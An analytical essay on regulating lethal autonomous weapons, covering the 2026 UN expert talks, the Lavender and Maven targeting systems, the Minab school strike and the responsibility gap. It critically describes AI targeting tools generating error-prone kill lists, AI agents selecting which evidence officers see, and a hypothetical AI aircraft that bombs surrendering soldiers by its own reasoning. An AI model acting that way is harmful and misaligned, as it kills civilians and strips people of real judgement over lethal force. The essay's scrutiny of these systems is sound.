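In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draw up "elements" of a possible instrument, without saying whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news article based on the conference documents, describes the group's report.

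The experts describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a weapon, combined with other technology, that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention and can cause death. They exclude attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the timing. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained shortly before the group adopted the report that the description depends on what a weapon can do, not on its purpose or main function. He said a "specific group of targets" means one that the staff have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. By that reading, people choose the target when they send a munition against the tank column on the coast road, but not when they send it to find any tank.

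The wording on human control changed over time. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the experts' December draft, still used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which did not specify when a person must exercise them. In an earlier consultation, described in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand.

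The final report keeps the requirement with slightly different words. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, has in den Bosch describing a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. The report specifies how people exercise them, and "context-appropriate" no longer appears in the chair's summary. Among its measures for complying with the law, it calls on states to:

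- operate these weapons under a responsible human chain of command
- place appropriate limits on target types, duration, area and scale
- make it possible to stop or disable the weapon, where feasible
- guard against biased data and automation bias.

The report also makes clear that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

That list of limits is almost the same as the Red Cross's, but its consequences differ. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye put on record that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct control. A government that shares this view can accept the whole report without changing anything about its weapons.

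Stronger wording disappeared in the last week. The December draft said that states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair, In den Bosch, removed that paragraph. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that week's debate, shows that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. The chair also changed a passage that had called on states to ensure an understanding of the weapons. It now calls on states to ensure that the weapons can be understood. An army could arguably meet the new version with a weapon that its engineers understand but its operators don't.

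Reactions were fairly forgiving. Switzerland called the text "a possible landing zone". Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to build on the text. On 1 September, before these final cuts, Bonnie Docherty had welcomed the draft's mix of prohibitions and regulations in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC was harsher. According to 日本時事新聞, it told states that the experts had failed to agree on the substance of any prohibition or restriction and had only confirmed general principles of law. The report contains neither of the ICRC's two proposed bans, although the one on unpredictable weapons had wide support.

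### The decision of 21 November

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November for a Review Conference, which takes place every five years. It was due to end on Friday 20 November but ran until after four o'clock on Saturday morning. Delegates spent hours on a few words, according to the Reuters account in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), and Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. The conference never adopted its agenda.

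It did endorse the September report and give the experts two more years. They are to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature", setting out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how to implement it. The decision avoids the word "negotiate". In 2028 the experts will recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. 日本時事新聞 compares this with what the various sides had asked for:

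| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Formal meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 days a year |
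| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided nature | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 days a year |

This is some progress, because the experts now have to produce the instrument itself. But they have 20 days of formal meetings to do it, and they needed 30 to agree on elements that left out the hardest points. Their recommendation on legal force also requires consensus, so any state that blocked a treaty mandate this year can block a protocol in 2028. A non-binding text or another extension looks more likely than a treaty.

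The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems a fair assessment.

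The UN General Assembly gives a different impression because it decides by majority. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to adopt a resolution affirming that autonomous weapons must respect the laws of war. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

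Not all of those 163 states voted for a treaty, since an instrument can be non-binding. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding one. At the conference, it counted 98 that supported negotiating one or were open to it. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) found just over 70 ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 parties to the convention, barely half of the 128. Support falls as the commitment becomes more definite, so campaigners who quote only the largest number make the opposition look smaller than it is.

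Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also wants binding rules, as does Pope Leo, who made a similar case in his encyclical. Britain focused on keeping the talks within the CCW and preserving the consensus. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted "effective rules" more than legally binding ones.

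### The American and Russian case against a treaty

The United States argued for non-binding rules over a treaty in a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards (2026) quotes at length in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. It said that states can adopt non-binding rules sooner and update them faster as technology changes, while a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would bind only the countries that ratified it. It also said that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or need new prohibitions, and that existing practice shows autonomy can help armies follow the law and reduce the danger to civilians.

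The point about practice is valid but narrow. Guns that defend ships and munitions that home in on radars have been in service for decades, and some of them probably do spare civilians. But the Red Cross proposal would leave both lawful, within limits, and their record is very weak evidence about weapons that target people, which are the ones most supporters of a treaty want to ban.

The argument about separate regimes is more serious. Every treaty binds only the states that join it, and the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026. For a country like Japan, though, a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict its own forces but not its neighbours'. How much that matters depends on which weapons it would give up. An army that kept its radar-hunting munitions might lose little by giving up rifle-hunting ones, unless it expected to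 face large numbers of infantry and had too few soldiers of its own.

A state can quickly revise a non-binding rule, whether because the rule is too weak or because it has become inconvenient. The US government, for example, is free to rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command. A government that has built a command around such weapons will find it harder to agree to give up any of them, so the five years of talks that Washington proposed would probably have made binding limits harder for the United States to accept.

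Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it had seen no convincing argument for further restrictions. Like the United States, it believes these weapons can reduce harm. It also called human control an important part of complying with the law, but wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods" to each state. This narrows the disagreement, because Russia is claiming the right to decide what counts as human control rather than the right to do without it. But if every state has that right, no outsider can show that a state lacks human control. Austria made much the same point at that meeting when it warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

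Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials think governments should be prepared to consider this, while Russia says that moving to another forum would be counterproductive. A separate treaty could contain both Red Cross bans because opponents would have no veto, but it would begin without the states whose weapons worry people most.

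### How much autonomy the public accepts

Campaigners often say the public is on their side, and those who read the Martens Clause broadly think public conscience has legal weight. The best recent evidence, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), gives them some support. It reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland.

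Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three were non-lethal:

- analysing satellite images to find supply routes
- recommending safe evacuation routes
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications.

The other three involved lethal force:

- identifying possible targets for air strikes
- suggesting ways to attack during combat
- running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

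In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses and supported the fully autonomous defence system least. Support for the lethal uses fell as the machine took over more of the decision, most sharply when no human was involved.

Although the autonomous system ranked last, its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) In the other eight countries, people on average leaned towards finding it appropriate. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that public conscience already condemns such weapons. However, the question described a defensive system that attacks "enemy units", which is closer to a ship's gun than to a munition that searches for men with rifles. Jungherr and colleagues expect moral opposition to matter more if the question described an offensive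 weapon.

People's general views on AI predicted their support for its military use better than their views on killer robots did. Each extra point of belief in AI's benefits to society, such as economic growth, was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions made practically no difference to overall support, though it was associated with lower support for the autonomous lethal system in a separate analysis of that use. Oddly, people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more in favour of its military use. They may have thought their own army needed such a dangerous technology, but the survey can't show that.

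The nine countries do not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons. Respondents were also not asked about a treaty. A government that wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons against people could still expect less resistance from its public than one that tried to restrict military AI as a whole.

### Keeping nuclear launch decisions human

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of great powers reserving a decision for people. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.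 Russia was not part of either joint statement.

The Lima statement covers only the final decision. If software mistook a flock of birds for a missile attack and left a president ten minutes to respond, a launch in reply would still be a human decision, so the statement would make no difference. The 2022 pledge is better because it also keeps people involved in the actions that inform the president. Someone would have to look at the warning, and might notice the mistake.

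None of these pledges is a treaty or provides for inspections. Biden, who made both of the American pledges, has since left office. In December 2024, Congress passed a law making it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A law is harder to drop than a declaration, but this one deals less with the information a president receives. Before relying on the 2022 or 2024 statements, readers would need to confirm that the governments now in office stand by them.

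### Software that only proposes targets

A treaty based on the experts' definition would have the same weakness as the Lima statement. Under that definition, a lethal autonomous weapon system must be able to identify, select and engage a target. A decision support system identifies targets and does much of the selecting, but a person then releases the weapon. The definition also excludes attacks in which people decide on the target and the timing, as an officer formally does by approving a proposal. An air campaign could therefore take a thousand targets a day from software and remain almost entirely outside the treaty.

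The boundary might even encourage armies to add human approval in name only. Suppose a treaty banned the rifle version of the munition. An army could add a screen that showed each match to an operator for three seconds, with a button to approve it. The operator would be no better placed to judge the target than the person in Horowitz and Scharre's example who presses a button whenever a light comes on, but the army could say that a human had chosen every target. To prevent this, a treaty would have to define what counts as deciding on a target. It might require that the operator see the evidence, have time to consider it and be free to refuse.

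There is a case for extending the treaty to decision support instead, since much military use of AI already happens there, but doing so would probably cause the talks to fail. The experts took three years to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, and "software that helps to choose targets" could cover anything from a targeting system to a shared spreadsheet. The public might not demand the extension either, since of the three lethal uses in the nine-country survey, people were most comfortable with AI that identifies targets for air strikes.

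A ban would be the wrong tool here, because nobody wants to forbid analysts from using computers. The measures the experts recommend against automation bias and biased data would suit this software just as well, and the people who use it already have a duty to verify targets. A defence ministry could issue a national order requiring its own targeting staff to follow those measures, without waiting for 2028. Russia and the United States have argued that existing law is enough, so they would have little reason to object.

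## Giving people the time and information to judge a target

Armed forces that use decision support software tend to answer critics by pointing to the person who approves each strike. For example, less than two weeks into the 2026 war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote in a post that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). This could be true of every strike in the war without establishing who chose the targets.

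A strike can require an officer's approval without the officer's judgement affecting who is killed. The officer may have no time to open the file, or the file may contain only the evidence in favour of a strike. Superiors may have told staff to treat the software's answer as an order.

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) offers a useful test in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*. If someone asks why an aircraft bombed this house and not the one next door, the content of a person's judgement has to be part of the answer. It is not enough that the bomb would not have been dropped if the person hadn't clicked.

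### Lavender, as six officers described it

The best-known case comes from Gaza. *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, relies on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had worked with AI that generated targets.

In their account, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned from files on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and looked for people who resembled them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests features that might raise a rating in such a system, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak,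 the list held 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior fighters.

About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about a person's links to Hamas 90% of the time. After that, the officers say, the army let them adopt the list without looking at the intelligence behind it. One of them, a senior officer called B., said he "had zero added value as a human". He spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day, checking only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

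That check could not catch the most common mistake, which B. says happened when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son or an older brother. It also could not catch mistakes in which the target was a male police officer or civil defence worker, or a man who shared a militant's name and nickname.

Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted staff when a listed man came home. The air force then usually bombed the house at night with the family inside, and for junior targets it used unguided bombs to save the expensive ones. Two officers say the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target in the first weeks. B. remembers the figure falling to five after a week and then rising again. For senior commanders, the army sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths, and in one case about 300.

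At 20 seconds per target, checking the whole list would take about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish it in three working days. At 15 minutes per target, it would take 9,250 hours, which 100 officers working eight-hour days could complete in under 12 days. One officer defended the short checks by saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower, and that war leaves no time to investigate every target. These figures support the point about manpower more than the point about time, although a proper investigation before the war took far longer than 15 minutes.

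If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. A post from West Point's Lieber Institute also concludes that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure isn't a death toll. The error rate may have been higher than 10%. B. says officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, which added people who looked less like militants than those in the sample.

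People did make decisions that shaped the bombing. They chose the threshold, set how many civilians a strike could kill, and decided to include civil defence workers in the training data. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped, and only later saw this as a serious decision. By Davidovic's test, these choices explain who died better than B.'s 20-second checks do.

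B. also defended the system much as Arkin might have. Everyone in his unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and he trusted statistics more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." But other officers described a vengeful mood behind the high casualty limits. If both accounts are right, an unemotional system helped soldiers reach limits that angry people had set.

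### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejects this account. The IDF told *The Guardian* that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI that identifies militants or predicts who is one. In a longer statement, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that a person's presence in the database can never be the sole basis for an attack. According to the statement, an analyst has to examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve the target, and a commander decides on the strike. The IDF also says that its commanders weigh expected civilian harm separately for each strike, never by category.

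Most of that describes what the procedures require, while the officers describe what they did over a few weeks. Both accounts could be accurate if staff ignored the procedures or superiors relaxed them. The two accounts conflict directly over whether the army uses software to predict who is a militant. On this point, +972 Magazine cites evidence besides its sources. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The lecture doesn't show that this tool was Lavender, but it is hard to reconcile with such a broad denial.

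The officers' accounts also leave the timing unclear. One says that mass strikes on junior militants stopped after the first week or two, which is about when the others say the army gave sweeping approval to use the list. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully check the reports unless the IDF opens its systems. Until then, the 20-second figure remains an allegation, but it is specific enough that records of how long analysts kept each file open would do much to settle it.

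### A thousand targets in a day

In its war with Iran, the United States used the Maven Smart System, a platform that Palantir built for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. In 2024, the version used in the Middle East drew on 179 data sources. Computer vision puts a yellow box around possible targets in satellite or drone images. The user selects one, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can order the attack on the same screen. Staff previously needed eight or nine separate systems to do this.

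CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in how many targets the United States could strike in a day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 after a month, an average of about 430 a day. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

CSIS also says that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence is that people can easily check the software's labels within the platform, but this does not show that they had time to do so during the war. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target. He gave no figure, so his claim is no better supported.

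### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media count 168 children and 14 teachers. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times, a wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website.

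Official findings are scarce. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that at least one American missile had hit the school, and that the government had neither accepted blame nor formally released the results of the Pentagon's inquiry. The government still hadn't released them in late November. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

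Everything else about the cause comes from journalists, mostly quoting unnamed officials. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays what three sources told CNN, that the targeting platform carried warnings to recheck old intelligence and staff ignored them for "expediency". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* suggests that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target, but if CNN's sources are right, the warnings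 gave them one.

Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. This doesn't necessarily contradict Semafor's sources, who blame people. If the building was still listed in the database as a naval facility, that entry would lead software to propose it and an officer to approve it. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI had played a part, and that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

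Lavender's reviewers reportedly lacked time, but at Minab the building had been in the files for years. A reviewer who had an afternoon but saw only the official entry would probably still have approved the building as a target. A five-minute check of an online map and the school's website might have saved the children.

### Seconds per target

The time available for each decision is easy to calculate:

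seconds per target = reviewers × 3,600 ÷ targets per hour

The best-known figure for the pace of targeting decisions comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped to develop Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps used a cell of about 20 people to match the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Army leaders then hoped that firing units could make "one thousand high-quality decisions" in an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. The corps also named a regular check on the system after this number, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications. A general in the corps gave Maven a grade of "C".

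If 20 people divide 1,000 decisions an hour among themselves, they have 72 seconds for each. If each decision takes 15 minutes, they can make only 80 an hour, and making 1,000 would take 250 people. If only five of the 20 review targets, they have 18 seconds for each of the 1,000 decisions, slightly less than B. says he spent.

Probasco doesn't say that 20 people would make all 1,000 decisions, so the 72 seconds is a warning about what the goal could mean rather than a description of Army practice. The time available to judge a strike also depends on the mix of decisions. If 900 of the 1,000 were dismissals that took 20 seconds each, a reviewer would have nine minutes for each of the 100 possible strikes. Quick dismissals are also safer for civilians, because a careless one usually means that the army misses a target and whoever was there is spared.

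The same calculation suggests that reviewers in the Iran war may have had more time than the headlines imply. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, so twenty reviewers on duty around the clock would have almost 29 minutes for each. They would have less time at the start of a campaign, when hundreds of strikes have to land close together, but staff can prepare most of those beforehand. The pace alone therefore doesn't prove that nobody had time to think. An outsider would also need to know how many people were reviewing targets and what else they had to do.

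### When the machine disagrees

Extra time helps only if people use it to question the machine, and two experiments from 2024 show how easily they defer to it instead. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues had more than 500 people play the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw a quick series of images, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to decide from memory whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their decision. When it disagreed, they usually did. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

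The participants were students and online volunteers, and they saw the images so briefly that they had little evidence of their own to weigh against the robot's advice. It may be sensible to defer if you barely saw a picture and don't know that the advice is random. But a reviewer who has 20 seconds and no access to the underlying intelligence is in much the same position.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger test, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They asked people to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A brief introduction to AI might therefore lead military staff to rely on it too much.

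Both experiments used simple recommendations, but a current language model can also write a fluent paragraph explaining why the man in the house is a rocket commander. This explanation may give the reviewer something to check, or it may just make the recommendation more persuasive. Neither experiment can show which effect is stronger.

### Civilian deaths as a number on a screen

Reviewers also have to judge proportionality, which software usually presents as a number. The lawyer Jessica Dorsey traces this habit to the Vietnam War. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, Dorsey (2025) argues that relying too heavily on computer models can displace the contextual judgement the law requires and make civilian harm seem normal. Dorsey insists that the attacker's duties to take constant care and precautions begin before the proportionality assessment and continue during it.

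In the earlier case of the house at night, a screen that reads "expected civilian deaths: 3, limit: 15" shows the commander a comparison that has already been made. Nothing on it prompts the commander to ask whether waiting until the man leaves at dawn would put nobody else at risk. The limit is also the same whatever the strike would achieve, so 15 deaths would be as acceptable in a strike on a cook as in one on the head of the rocket unit.

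An army can also use casualty figures to restrain its commanders. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that the casualty figure for a low-level commander was typically zero. A strike likely to kill 15 civilians required special permission from the head of Central Command. A senior officer therefore had to think about the attack, whereas in the +972 Magazine account junior officers could stop thinking about it because they had a similar number. An army can meet much of Dorsey's concern by using casualty estimates to decide who must look at a strike, but never as permission to carry it out. Abolishing the estimates would be a mistake, because investigators could no longer compare what commanders expected with what happened.

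The legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos goes further in *Double elevation* (2020), arguing that the law of war cannot be reduced to an algorithm. Kalpouzos thinks that once people treat judgement as a kind of calculation, law ends up serving mechanisation. The alternative is a law of war that makes room for emotion and imagination and depends on somebody's judgement in a particular situation.

Kalpouzos's argument has held up only partly as a prediction about technology. Language models don't need anyone to code the law rule by rule, and the best ones recognise its rules well, though the larger models in the WARBENCH test made mistakes on close questions of proportionality. The argument is stronger as a claim that the law requires a value judgement that a person is willing to defend, which a better model wouldn't change. But it is little comfort to a family harmed by a person's decision when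 a machine would have spared them.

### When an agent chooses what the officer sees

Journalists and analysts describe Lavender and Maven as mostly ranking or labelling things for people to look at. AI agents can do more. Davidovic uses "agent" to mean a language model with tools and a memory that plans its own steps towards a goal and repeats them until it gets there.

In Davidovic's example, a commander says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks an AI agent which one. The agent might send a drone for a closer look, decide which of two conflicting sensors to trust, notice a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes even though nobody told it to look for blue, and report back. Older software could not have taken such a request in the middle of an operation, because programmers had to set its goals in advance.

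Each ability that makes the agent useful also takes a judgement away from people. The agent gathers evidence on its own initiative, so it decides when it has enough and when to consult a person. Even if it is instructed to ask when unsure, it interprets what "unsure" means. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones and can reorder them as the situation changes. Its memory of earlier operations may lead it to treat two cases differently when they look identical to the officer, who can't tell whether the difference comes from relevant information or a mistake.

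By the time an officer sees a proposed target, then, the agent has made most of the choices that led to the proposal. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police left out a video that proves the alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the police's selection of evidence explains the mistake.

Davidovic considers several objections. One is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent, but that judgement may be too far from a given strike to explain it. Another is that people could supervise the agent as it works, but it makes so many choices so fast that they would need another AI to keep track. Davidovic concludes that such agents are incompatible with human judgement in gathering and combining the data behind lethal decisions, and that for now nobody can justify using them for that work.

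Staff officers have also always selected what their commanders see. The note about the school in Minab was lost between two databases, and no agent caused the loss. But a commander can question a staff officer, who knows the reasons for the selection and can be disciplined for leaving something out. An agent can answer questions too, but its answer may not match what led to its choice. Davidovic's conclusion therefore seems right for an agent that hides what it discarded, but too strong for one that keeps a complete record that a reviewer has time to read.

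Davidovic admits there is no public evidence that the battle-management platform in the paper's main example has a language model at its core. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic thinks a ban is unrealistic and instead recommends better testing, some hard limits that no language model is allowed to interpret, and a maximum distance between human judgement and the result. The paper also warns that where human judgement can't be effective, insisting on it is "window dressing" that distracts from other safeguards. Supporters of rehumanisation should take that warning seriously, because they could easily settle for an officer's signature at the end of an agent's work.

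### Four changes and what they cost

A force that wants its reviewers to judge targets can change their workload and what their screens show. The table assumes that a basic review takes 15 minutes, plus five minutes to make a first judgement without seeing the machine's answer and another five to read the evidence against a strike. Each row adds a measure to those in the row above. The last column shows how many reviewers must be on duty at any time to handle 1,000 targets a day, the pace of the first day in Iran.

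| Arrangement | Reviewer minutes per target | Targets an hour with 20 reviewers | Reviewers on duty for 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic review, with a cap of four an hour each | 15 | 80 | 11 |
| First judgement before the machine's answer | 20 | 60 | 14 |
| Evidence against the strike | 25 | 48 | 18 |
| A second, independent reviewer | 50 | 24 | 35 |

The full set takes 105 people across three shifts, a twentieth of the staff in the 2003 targeting cell. A force that no longer needs most of those posts can spare that many. At 1,000 decisions an hour, the force would need more than 800 reviewers on duty at once, which no headquarters is likely to provide. The harder problem may be finding qualified people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 he could barely fill targeting jobs.

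A cap on targets per reviewer matters most, because without one every delay elsewhere reduces the time reviewers have to think. With a cap, proposals that arrive too fast wait in a queue, and the time for each review stays the same. Commanders will want to get around the cap on busy days, and the easiest way is to count a batch of 60 houses as one target, so the rule should count each place a weapon will hit. A cap can't ensure that reviewers use the time it gives them, since a bored reviewer can still approve a file after looking at it for ten seconds of the allotted 15 minutes.

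Asking for a judgement before showing the machine's answer gives reviewers a view of their own to defend. But Holbrook's participants also decided first, and most of them still gave in. The record is more useful if reviewers who change their minds have to say what new fact persuaded them, or if every disagreement goes to someone else. Even with the score hidden, reviewers can tell that a file reached them only because the machine picked it. Mixing in files that the machine rated low would help and would also test the reviewers, though it would add to their work.

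The screen should show the age of the newest image, which sources disagree, how far the case is above the threshold, and what else could explain the same data, such as a borrowed phone. A single confidence figure can mislead. Lavender's 90% referred to whether people had links to Hamas, not to who was at home that night. Warnings also lose their effect when there are too many. If CNN's sources are right about Minab, the platform displayed the warning and staff carried on anyway. A file with old images should lock until someone obtains new ones. This will delay some good strikes when clouds cover the target or no drone is free.

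A second reviewer doubles the work of review, and the benefit depends on the two being independent. If each misses one bad target in five, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in 25. If they read the same outdated entry, they'll make the same mistake, as the repeated reviews of the Minab building suggest. The second reviewer therefore needs other sources, should not see the first one's answer, and ideally works for a different boss. A force without enough staff to do this for every target could keep it for homes and for targets whose database entries haven't been updated in a year.

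### Delay, and software that looks for civilians

The time allowed for a review should depend on what is likely to happen during the wait. Commanders can reasonably point out that waiting also kills civilians. If a launcher fires at a town every ten minutes, a 25-minute review could allow two more salvoes. A force needs a faster procedure for such cases, with a short list of what qualifies and a senior officer who answers for using it. But the school in Minab had stood there for years, and the junior militants in the +972 Magazine account were at home in bed. Few targets of that kind would have become more dangerous over the next half hour, and using software to produce targets quickly doesn't make any of them more urgent.

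The other reply is that AI can protect civilians. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions nobody challenges. AI that merely copies current military tasks can make that kind of error faster. Lewis also says that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times suggest a seemingly simple one that would automatically compare the target database with public maps.

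Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for recommending targets until there are rules for it, and argues that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have actually suffered. Judging by the record so far, this is a fair criticism of the claim that faster targeting protects people, but a weaker objection to software that can only take targets off a list. If a map check mistakes a barracks for a school, the army loses the chance to strike it, or an hour while somebody looks again, whereas Lavender's mistakes could kill a family. An enemy who learns what the software looks for will probably start parking launchers beside playgrounds, so officers would still need a way to overrule it, and should have to record their reasons.

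## Assigning responsibility, preparing people and checking the result

Officers can record why they followed or overruled targeting software. These records achieve little unless someone could later be held responsible for the deaths, and some critics of autonomous weapons doubt that anyone fairly could be.

### A massacre with nobody to blame

Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, illustrates it with an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the AI has full information and a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would tie up too many troops. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

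Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commander or the machine, and rejects all three. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The army wanted this weapon because it chooses its own targets, but the more it does so, the less the commander controls the result. This weakens the comparison with an artillery officer, who answers for shells that land off target. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer, and in a way that would make punishing the wrong machine a serious injustice.

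Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders don't control but are too young to be blamed for them. This problem would remain even if child soldiers were reliable. Sparrow remarks that a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height.

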